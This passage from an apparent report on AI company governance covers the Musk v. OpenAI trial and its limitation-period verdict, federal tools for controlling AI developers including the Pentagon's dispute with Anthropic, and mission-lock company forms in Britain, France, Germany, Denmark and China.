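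These rulings go further than the 2005 decision about a professorship in Los Angeles, in which the donor had a written agreement. They also let Musk go to trial after California's attorney general had refused to let him sue in the state's name. They do not bind other courts, but donors can cite them in later cases.

The judge dismissed the claims that Microsoft had interfered with a contract and unjustly enriched itself, but she let a jury hear the claim that it had aided a breach of duty. In allowing that claim, she relied partly on a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, doubted that OpenAI's big donors had funded an open project so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

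*ChatGPT Is Eating the World* reports that Musk dropped both fraud claims just before the trial. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and the aiding claim against Microsoft.

### What Musk had to prove

A charitable trust requires someone who intends to create one, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. The plaintiff must also show that whoever held the property departed from that purpose. A gift for a charity's general use does not create such a trust, but a gift for medical research does, even if the recipient is a research hospital. Musk said he gave on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source.

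To prove unjust enrichment, Musk had to show that the defendants received a benefit and unjustly kept it at his expense. Aiding a breach requires substantial help and actual knowledge that someone else is breaching a duty. The table matches the main evidence from the January order and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) to these elements.

| Element | Musk's evidence | Defendants' answer |
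|---|---|---|
| He gave money for a specific charitable purpose | A 2015 message to Altman calling governance "critical"; the 2017 emails | The gifts were too general to create a trust |
| OpenAI departed from the purpose | Staff and technology moved to a for-profit, which made exclusive deals with Microsoft | The nonprofit's stake is worth roughly $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded in the world |
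| The defendants unjustly kept a benefit at his expense | Brockman's stake of about $30 billion; Altman's holdings in companies that deal with OpenAI | Musk never expected payment for his donations, and sued because he had failed to get control |
| Microsoft knew of a breach and helped | Scott's email; $13 billion of investment | Nobody had told it of duties to Musk, and OpenAI's contracts stated that the deals breached no obligation |

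The specific purpose was probably the hardest element for Musk to prove. His clearest demand that OpenAI remain a nonprofit came in September 2017, after he had given most of the money, and his earlier messages read more like shared hopes than conditions. An attorney general could avoid this problem by relying on the charity's founding documents.

Musk had a better case that OpenAI had departed from its purpose. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's reply about the $200 billion stake helps to show that the charity was paid, but not that a charity set up to develop AI for the public could exchange that work for shares.

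Much of the trial was about honesty. Molo told the jurors that unless they trusted Altman, the defendants could not win, while OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The jurors heard very little about AI safety. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly excluded evidence about it because the case concerned an alleged breach of trust, and Law360 quotes her as saying that a trial over harm to humanity "is not this trial". She also found it ironic that Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

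### The verdict

The trial began on April 27, 2026. The nine jurors began deliberating on May 18 and, in less than two hours, unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI too late. The claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust also failed, because it depended on the charitable trust claim against OpenAI, as Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* explains.

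The jury was only advisory, so the judge made the final decision. She adopted the jury's findings as the court's own and dismissed the claims from the bench, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support those findings (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

The judge was already hearing evidence on remedies, without the jury, when the verdict came. According to court filings, Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had credited him with 50% to 75% of OpenAI's success and estimated its wrongful gains at $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion. Those gains would be roughly 1,700 to 2,900 times what Musk gave. The $134 billion figure in some press reports also includes an estimate for Microsoft. Musk wanted any award to go to OpenAI's charity and asked the court to undo the for-profit structure.

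### Why the claims were too late

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two to sue for unjust enrichment. He filed on August 5, 2024, so the trust claim was late if the time limit had started running before August 5, 2021, and the enrichment claim was late if it had started before August 5, 2022. He did not sue Microsoft until November 14, 2024, so the cut-off for the aiding claim was November 14, 2021. The American Bazaar lists the same three dates.

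Under California's discovery rule, the limitations period starts only when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. The jurors therefore had to decide what Musk knew, or should have found out, before each cut-off date. The table applies the three-year limit to the main events.

| Event | Date | Three years ended |
|---|---|---|
| Musk begins to suspect that he is "being swindled" | 2017 | 2020 |
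| Altman sends him the term sheet | August 31, 2018 | August 31, 2021 |
| OpenAI announces the for-profit subsidiary | March 11, 2019 | March 11, 2022 |
| Microsoft invests $1 billion | July 2019 | July 2022 |
| Musk writes that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI | September 2020 | September 2023 |
| Microsoft invests $2 billion | March 2021 | March 2024 |
| Microsoft invests $10 billion | January 2023 | January 2026 |

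Only the last date would have made the charitable trust claim timely. It would also have made the unjust enrichment claim timely, because the two-year limit on that claim would have run until January 2025. Musk argued for that date, saying that OpenAI had changed gradually, hidden how much it had moved out of the nonprofit, and announced an illusory profit cap. OpenAI argued that he had known enough by 2017, or by 2019 at the latest.

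The jurors did not say which date they chose. Musk's public comment from September 2020 must have been difficult to explain, because he made it almost a year before the earliest cut-off. He may well have learned important details later, but under the discovery rule the limitations period can start before a plaintiff knows everything, and a plaintiff with good reason to suspect a wrong is expected to investigate. In 2019 Musk knew that OpenAI had a for-profit arm with outside investors, and he could have asked what it owned and how high the cap was.

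In January, Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss the claims as untimely, on much the same evidence. At that stage she had to read it in the light most favourable to Musk, whereas the jurors could decide whether they believed him.

### What nobody decided

The jurors skipped the questions about whether Musk had proved his claims, according to Exlitem. The court therefore never determined:

- whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust
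- whether OpenAI broke it
- whether Altman or Brockman enriched themselves unjustly
- whether Microsoft knowingly helped
- whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should have cost him the case anyway.

William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision" but a substantive one. The jurors did weigh evidence and reject Musk's account of when he learned of the alleged wrongdoing, but that finding does not clear OpenAI of it. OpenAI's timing defence even depended on showing that its turn towards profit had been visible for years.

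Musk said the outcome would create "a precedent to loot charities", but a finding about what one donor knew in 2021 sets little precedent for anyone else. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* complains, more accurately, that the questions about donors' intentions remain unanswered.

### Can a charity change too slowly to be sued?

The result suggests that a charity could escape its charitable purpose by changing in small steps, each defensible, until the deadline for challenging the most important one had passed. In 2019 OpenAI could say that the nonprofit was still in charge and that investors' profits were capped. If a donor had sued then, OpenAI might have answered that he had lost nothing yet. It gave a similar answer to the groups that petitioned California's attorney general in 2025. The deadline also hurts donors who believe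 reassurances, because their claims weaken the longer they wait.

But prompt lawsuits protect charities too. In March 2022, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT and had taken $3 billion from Microsoft. If Musk had sued by then, the court could have ordered the subsidiary to return technology to the nonprofit with much less disruption. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth about $852 billion, and undoing its structure would have hurt employees and investors who had no part in the events of 2017. A donor who could wait indefinitely might also save the claim until it did the most damage. Savitt accused Musk of doing this, since Musk owned a competitor by 2024.

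California courts sometimes treat a series of wrongs as separate, each with its own deadline for filing suit. On that theory, a donor who missed the deadline to challenge the 2019 transfer could still challenge the 2023 investment, but only by showing that the investment was a new breach and not just a consequence of the earlier one.

The attorney general also has much longer to sue than a donor. California's Government Code gives him ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so he could probably challenge the 2019 transfer until 2029. Giving him more time is sensible because he is not a competitor and may hear of a breach late. But it helps only if he is willing to sue, and he has already agreed, with conditions, not to oppose the 2025 recapitalization. Donors to an AI charity could protect themselves better by requiring it to confirm each year that it was meeting the conditions of their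 gifts.

### The appeal

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. He called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a fig leaf (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). She had told the parties that she would follow her oral dismissal with a brief written ruling. Federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to make her own findings of fact, so the appeal would challenge her findings more than the jury's.

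Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested Musk would have difficulty on appeal for this reason. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought successful appeals over time limits were very rare. Musk would have a better chance if he could identify a legal error, for example in the jury instructions on when the time limit began to run, because the Ninth Circuit would consider that question afresh.

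The antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims could delay the appeal, because a party normally cannot appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them. In late May, Musk's lawyers were preparing for both an appeal and a possible second phase (Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). The Ninth Circuit had issued no publicly known ruling by early December 2026. Even if Musk wins there on the time limit, he will still have to prove that his donations created a trust and that OpenAI breached it.

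## Government control of private AI developers for national security

The federal government can pressure an AI developer more directly than Musk, who needed a court's help to change OpenAI. The government is a customer, a regulator and sometimes a shareholder, and it can occasionally give orders. Its powers come from federal law, which overrides the state laws behind a company's charter, special shares and charitable duties. A mission lock may therefore fail against the government even if it works against investors.

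The table ranks the main tools by how far they displace the board's judgment, starting with the weakest.

| Tool | What the government controls | What the board still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Passive shareholding | Nothing directly | Everything |
| Procurement exclusion | Its own purchases and its contractors' work for it | Whether to accept the government's terms or lose the business |
| Export controls | Sales and transfers of technology to foreigners | Everything else |
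| Foreign investment review | Whether a foreigner may invest, and on what conditions | Whether to take the money on those conditions |
| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions | Anything not on the list |
| Defense Production Act order | Which orders the company must fill first | The rest of the business |
| Proxy board | Who may serve on the board of a foreign-owned contractor | Day-to-day business, but with directors the government has approved |
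| Nationalization | The whole company | Whatever the government leaves to it |

The tools are ranked by legal force, and a legally weak tool can still do a lot of damage. Procurement exclusion ranks second from the bottom, but it put Anthropic at risk of losing billions of dollars.

### Foreign money and classified work

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews deals that would give foreigners control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also reviewed smaller investments in companies with critical technology, if the investor would get a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. CFIUS can clear a deal, negotiate a mitigation agreement or refer the deal to the president, who can block it. A mitigation agreement might keep the investor out of the company's laboratories,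 reserve board seats for American citizens and require an outside monitor.

In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had made a Saudi Aramco fund sell its stake in Rain AI, a chip start-up backed by Sam Altman. Large developers also raise money abroad; for example, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024. But CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, has no authority over a company whose investors are all American.

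Companies that want to do classified work face separate rules on foreign ownership, control or influence. Under a special security agreement, a foreign parent keeps some seats on the board of its American subsidiary, but American outside directors with security clearances must outnumber its representatives. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, the British arms maker, works this way. Under a proxy agreement, the parent gives its votes to American citizens approved by the government, but keeps the profits and a say in a few matters, such as a merger. Anthropic's trust separates votes from profits in a similar way, but its trustees don't need government approval.

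### Licences, orders and shares

The Commerce Department decides which chips, software and technical knowledge need an export licence. In January 2025 it extended these controls to the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Export controls let the government block a company's sales to foreign customers, but not force it to sell to anyone.

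The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, and the Act protects companies from damages claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report their largest training runs, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

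No court has decided whether the Act can force a developer to supply a model without its safety limits. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, so a developer could argue that an unrestricted model is a different product. That argument is fairly good if the government wants the model retrained, but weaker if it wants the same model under a contract with fewer restrictions.

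The government also has power over some companies through shares it holds. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the national security agreement gave the government a golden share, which means the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, shift production abroad or close certain plants early. A veto over closing a plant works much like an order to keep it open. That September, U.S. Steel reportedly dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary objected. A similar veto at an AI developer could keep it from withdrawing a model it had come to consider dangerous.

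The Intel stake gives the government far less formal power. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. It has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military has used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms had always barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets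 by itself. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter the model or shut it down once it was running on the department's systems.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while invoking the act would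 treat it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company under two statutes. Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore sued there and in California on the same day, and the two courts reached opposite results.

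| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage | Yes, because it might design Claude to refuse military tasks |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government excluded it for refusing an essential contract term |
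| Due process | Anthropic got no chance to respond beforehand | It got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion |

The difference in wording explains only part of this, because the judges also read similar evidence differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas relied on Claude's past refusals of government users' requests, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Lin gave little weight to what appear to be the same incidents. The refusals she discussed happened because a health agency was using the ordinary commercial model. An Anthropic executive had questioned the operation, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the department he had no objection.

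Lin also found signs that the official reasons were a pretext. The department's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The record contained no discussion of less drastic measures, which the statute required the department to consider. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

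Katsas counted Anthropic's training of Claude to follow a set of written principles among the company's restrictions, and concluded that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block military tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Any developer that builds its mission into its product by training its models to refuse harmful requests could raise a similar fear. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

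Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition was publicly known by early December.

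Until then, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and the work its contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider measures. She found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the other designation set aside, though agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with the company.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is that elected leaders, unlike a software supplier, answer to voters and the courts for how the military uses force. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the department had good reason to look for another supplier.

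Anthropic answered that it was describing what its product could safely do and had never objected to a particular operation. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to a competitor. It told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

Lin agreed that the department could choose its own suppliers. The harder issue is how severely it may penalize a company for refusing. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together, if reinstated, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least twenty times as much. The argument about accountability justifies ending the contract, and perhaps keeping Claude out of weapons systems that contractors build. It does not justify Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors,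 which the government's lawyers conceded no statute authorized. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the lawyers also told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers.

### What directors owe when the government makes a demand

If Hegseth had carried out his other threat and ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the two limits, and the order had been lawful, the directors would have had to obey it whatever the charter said. A Delaware corporation can pursue only lawful purposes, so knowingly defying the order would have been a breach of duty even if the directors did it for the mission. They could still have challenged the order in court, complied under protest and supplied no more than it required.

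A company can lawfully refuse the government if the government is only threatening to withdraw its business. The board of a PBC like Anthropic may refuse and openly give public safety as its reason, even if this costs the company $2 billion. The board may also give in. Supplying Claude for a task at which the company thinks Claude is unreliable is hard to reconcile with "responsible development", but the directors' duty to balance competing interests leaves them free to do it. A shareholder who sued over either decision would probably lose. Anthropic's trust could replace directors who gave in, but probably not before they signed the contract.

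At OpenAI, the directors' duties depend first on whether using a model in autonomous weapons is a "safety and security" issue. If it is, the mission-only rule applies, and the company's directors could not consider what losing the contract would cost shareholders, though they could still argue that refusing would hand the work to a less careful rival. The OpenAI Foundation's directors have a stricter duty. If they concluded that the use would harm humanity overall, they would have to use their powers against it, regardless of the value of the Foundation's stake. If they gave in to mere pressure, an attorney general could ask why.

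A valid federal order would also limit the Foundation, because neither its directors nor a state attorney general could tell the company to disobey. The directors would still have a duty to consider whether to contest the order and to look for other ways to serve the Foundation's purpose.

In practice, a government order can be hard to distinguish from pressure. Hegseth's announcement of February 27 read like a binding order to every military contractor, and several law firms warned clients that it might be best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Directors who receive such a demand should find out which statute authorizes it before treating it as law.

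### Public stakes and nationalization

Some people want the public to own part of the AI industry, or all of it. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, which would go into a fund for all American adults. If the fund kept the shares and bore its part of each year's dilution, its stake in a company after ten years would be:

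$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 22\%$$

Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, called for nationalization in Politico in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the government would take charge of the most advanced AI work before the end of the decade, probably through close partnerships with companies rather than ownership.

Supporters of public ownership can argue that private shareholders have little reason to consider the harm AI may do to outsiders. A single public owner could also slow development without fearing that a domestic rival would overtake it, and could protect model weights from foreign spies. A public fund would share the profits more widely, even if it had no voting rights.

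But a government with a large stake would also gain from rapid growth. A tenth of Anthropic would be worth about $150 billion at its offer price, so a safety rule that cut the share price by 5% would cost the government $7.5 billion. Full nationalization would be far more expensive, since the Constitution requires just compensation, and it would almost certainly need an act of Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority.

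The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives opponents of nationalization their best example. If the government had owned the company, officials could have dropped the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons without a public argument or a lawsuit. Private ownership allowed Anthropic to refuse, although OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

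## Company law and mission constraints outside the United States

British law lets a company make its mission the directors' main duty, French law provides for outsiders to check whether a company is pursuing its mission, and Chinese state bodies sometimes hold a small stake in a company that comes with a board seat. No leading AI developer outside the United States is known to have a mission lock as elaborate as Anthropic's, so how these arrangements would affect an AI company's mission is mostly a matter of inference.

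### Directors' duties in the United Kingdom

Section 172 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to do what they honestly believe will best "promote the success of the company" for its members, who are usually its shareholders. They must also consider other matters, including long-term consequences, employees and the company's effect on the community and the environment. The Act's official notes call this "enlightened shareholder value". Directors consider the public's interests only as a factor in deciding how to promote the company's success, so for an ordinary company the result is close to that under Delaware law.

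Under section 172(2) of the UK Companies Act 2006, if a company's purposes include something other than its members' benefit, its directors must, to that extent, promote those purposes instead. The provision most obviously applies to charities, but its wording covers any company. A British AI developer could make safe AI its main purpose in its articles of association, the equivalent of an American charter and bylaws. Its directors would then have to pursue safety, whereas the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation only have to balance it against profit.

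Only the company or its shareholders could enforce that duty. A shareholder with a single share can start a derivative claim but needs the court's permission to continue it. Cleary Gottlieb's *Derivative Claim Against Shell’s Board by Climate-Change Activist Shareholder is Refused Permission* explains that such claims are an exception to the principle that a company decides for itself whether to sue. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the court must refuse permission if a director following section 172 would not pursue the case.

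ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in the oil company Shell, tested these rules in February 2023. It alleged that Shell's directors were mismanaging climate risk and failing to comply with a Dutch court's order to cut emissions. Mr Justice Trower refused permission on the papers in May and, as Erskine Chambers' *ClientEarth v Shell plc & Ors [2023] EWHC 1897 (Ch)* (2023) records, again after a hearing in July. The Court of Appeal later declined to hear the case.

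In ClientEarth v Shell, Mr Justice Trower held that directors decide how much weight to give climate risk. ClientEarth had to show that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's approach, and its evidence did not show this. He also suspected that the charity was suing to advance its own policy goals rather than for Shell's benefit. A safety group that bought a few shares in an AI company would face both objections. Its claim might be stronger if the company's articles named safety as a purpose, because the group's goals and the company's would then overlap. But courts would still give great weight to the directors' good-faith view of what safety required.

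Shareholders have more direct power in Britain than in Delaware. A simple majority can remove a director at any time, although a company can give some shares extra votes on removal. Under the standard articles, holders of 75% of the votes can also order the board to do something, such as release a model. The same majority can normally rewrite the articles. Founders can entrench a mission clause by requiring a larger majority or a particular person's consent to change it, but the shareholders can still remove it if they agree unanimously.

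### The community interest company

Since 2005 British founders have also been able to form a community interest company (CIC), a business whose activities a reasonable person would consider beneficial to the community. Its central feature is an asset lock, which bars the company from transferring property for less than full value, except to another body with an asset lock or for the community's benefit. Shareholders may receive at most 35% of distributable profits as dividends, and if the company closes they get back no more than they paid for their shares.

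A CIC cannot turn itself into an ordinary company. A public regulator can investigate it, replace its directors and sue in its name. In principle, this makes a CIC's mission easier to enforce than a Delaware PBC's, but the regulator is one small office supervising tens of thousands of mostly small companies.

No major AI developer is known to be a CIC. The limits on returns would put off most investors who pay for large models. The asset lock would also do less for safety than its name suggests, because it protects the value of the company's assets rather than controlling their use. A CIC could sell a dangerous model to a reckless buyer as long as it got the full price and kept the money for the community.

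### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to secure legal independence after selling the company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to 9to5Google, summarizing an investigation by the magazine *1843*, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement was meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally, and gave an ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might create.

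The agreement and the board's full membership are not public. 9to5Google thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but that backing depends on a party willing to enforce it. If Google broke the agreement, DeepMind would presumably have to sue, and Google, as its only shareholder, could replace DeepMind's directors before they sued.

DeepMind's founders evidently wanted something stronger. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, including a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful technology. In her 2024 book *Supremacy*, the journalist Parmy Olson describes a plan for a "global interest company" without shareholders. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in spring 2021.

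DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned the shares and paid for the research, and in 2019 its parent, Alphabet, wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the technology. They had much more leverage in 2013, when they could have made a special share or an entrenched article a condition of the sale. Google might then have offered less or bought another company.

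Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded him in running the laboratory, reports directly to Google's chief executive. In *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, Nolan (2026) reports that several engineers fear the end of a longstanding firewall between the laboratory and its parent. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Any such autonomy seems to depend on Google's continued consent.

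### France's companies with a mission

Under France's 2019 PACTE law, every French company must be managed in its own interest while considering the social and environmental effects of its activities. A company can also become a *société à mission*, or company with a mission. According to Cairn.info, such a company must include both a purpose and specific social or environmental objectives in its articles.

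The monitoring is stricter than Delaware's. A mission committee, separate from the board and including at least one employee, reports every year on whether the company is pursuing its objectives. Companies with fewer than 50 employees can appoint one person instead. An independent body must also audit the company's progress, normally at least every two years. An AI developer with an objective such as "test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" would therefore have to show its records to an independent auditor.

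The penalty for failing the audit is mild. The public prosecutor or anyone with an interest in the matter can ask a court to order the company to stop calling itself a *société à mission*. More people can sue than in Delaware, but they can only have the label removed. Service-Public's *Quality of “mission business”* (2025), a French government guide, presents the status mainly as a way for a company to highlight its altruistic side, so losing it mostly harms the company's reputation.

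The status does not change who elects the directors. The food company Danone adopted it in 2020 with more than 99% of shareholders' votes. Less than a year later, after pressure from investment funds over the company's results, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the status, though Danone kept it.

Mistral, the leading French developer, does not appear to have mission status. Its *Legal notice* describes the company as a simplified joint-stock company and does not mention the status. *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* gives Mistral's mission as making frontier AI "open to all", but that is a statement on a website. Only the company's articles could settle the question, though a company that had qualified would probably advertise it. No other major AI developer is publicly known to have the status. Kyutai, a Paris laboratory that three wealthy backers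 funded with almost €300 million in 2023, is a nonprofit instead.

Mistral could adopt a stronger mission lock without changing its legal form. It is a simplified joint-stock company, whose articles can set almost any rules on who appoints its managers and who must consent to a decision, so they could give an outside safety body a veto. Investors would have to agree. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by the chip-equipment maker ASML and joined by the state investment bank Bpifrance, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). It is not known whether any of the investors has a veto of its own.

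### Foundations in Germany and Denmark

German and Danish founders who want steward-ownership usually give their company to a foundation. A foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it, and its board must follow the purpose its founder set. A public authority supervises the board and generally has to approve any change of purpose. Danish authorities can also remove the directors of a foundation that owns a business. State attorneys general supervise American charities in a similar way, but Denmark has one national agency that specializes in foundations that own companies.

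There is little evidence of how foundation ownership works for AI developers. Bosch and the retailer Schwarz Group, both largely foundation-owned, invested in the German developer Aleph Alpha in 2023, but their investment did not bind Aleph Alpha to a foundation's purpose. The closest Danish example is the company that runs the Gefion supercomputer. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns most of that company, which rents out computing power rather than developing leading models.

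Setting up a foundation is expensive for a young company, and German campaigners want a simpler alternative, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV), or company with bound assets. The governing parties promised it in their 2025 coalition agreement. The justice and finance ministries published an outline, BMJV and BMF's *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). It proposes that:

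- the company keeps all its profits, and members who leave get back at most what they put in
- nobody can repeal the lock or convert the company into an ordinary one
- members cannot sell or bequeath their membership, and generally have one vote each
- managers and lenders receive no payments linked to profit
- the federations that audit cooperatives check compliance every year or two.

This would remove almost everyone's financial reason to rush a release, including the managers', but it would also rule out nearly all the ways AI developers raise money. Mistral's 2025 investors paid €1.7 billion for about 14.5% of the company, valuing it at €11.7 billion, and they will double their money if its value doubles. A GmgV could offer them only a loan at a normal rate of interest, and it could not give its researchers shares either.

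The form would lock in the company's money more firmly than its mission. The ministries have not decided whether to require a sustainable or public-spirited purpose. They are considering letting founders add other permanent clauses, such as limits on what business the company may do or whether it may sell itself. A founder could use such a clause to commit the company to safe AI forever, but permanence is risky in a field that changes this fast. If OpenAI's original commitment to open-sourcing its technology had been unconditional and permanent, it might now oblige the company to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

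The proposal is not yet law, and business is mostly against it. DIHK (2026), the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, reports that only two of its 79 chambers saw a need for the new form. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2026), a free-market think tank, says opposition to an earlier version grew as people studied it more closely. But a motion in parliament urges the government to present a bill as soon as possible (Deutscher Bundestag). In October 2026 the government introduced a bill to modernize cooperatives, but in early November *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), a press release from Thorsten Luber, a succession adviser and critic, still described the new company form as planned.

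### The Party and the state in Chinese companies

Chinese company law requires companies to let the Communist Party set up an organization inside them and to provide what that organization needs for its activities. The Party's constitution calls for such an organization wherever at least three Party members work. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, the Party organization's formal role is to promote the Party's policies and see that the company obeys the law, and company law gives it no vote on the board.

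A special management share gives the Chinese state a more definite role. A state body buys about 1% of a company, often of the subsidiary that holds its licences, and receives far more rights than a 1% shareholder normally would. In 2021 Reuters reported that a state-backed firm had bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and could appoint one of its three directors. The Financial Times reported a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. Both groups develop leading AI models, but these subsidiaries run media and content businesses. Officials might be able to use these seats to influence decisions about models, but no public evidence shows that they have.

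DeepSeek probably employs enough Chinese Communist Party members to need a Party organization, but its internal arrangements are not public. As of 2025 it was not known to have a special management shareholder.

The Chinese state can influence a release without owning shares in the developer. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. These checks cover political content as well as safety. The state could therefore block a launch that a company's board wanted, but it would be harder to use this system to force one the board opposed, though officials also have leverage through licences, subsidies and contracts.

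### The rules compared

The table applies the four questions to the main forms. The last column covers only what is publicly known.

| Form | Purpose | Who appoints directors | Who may sue over the mission | Who may change the rules | Use by AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
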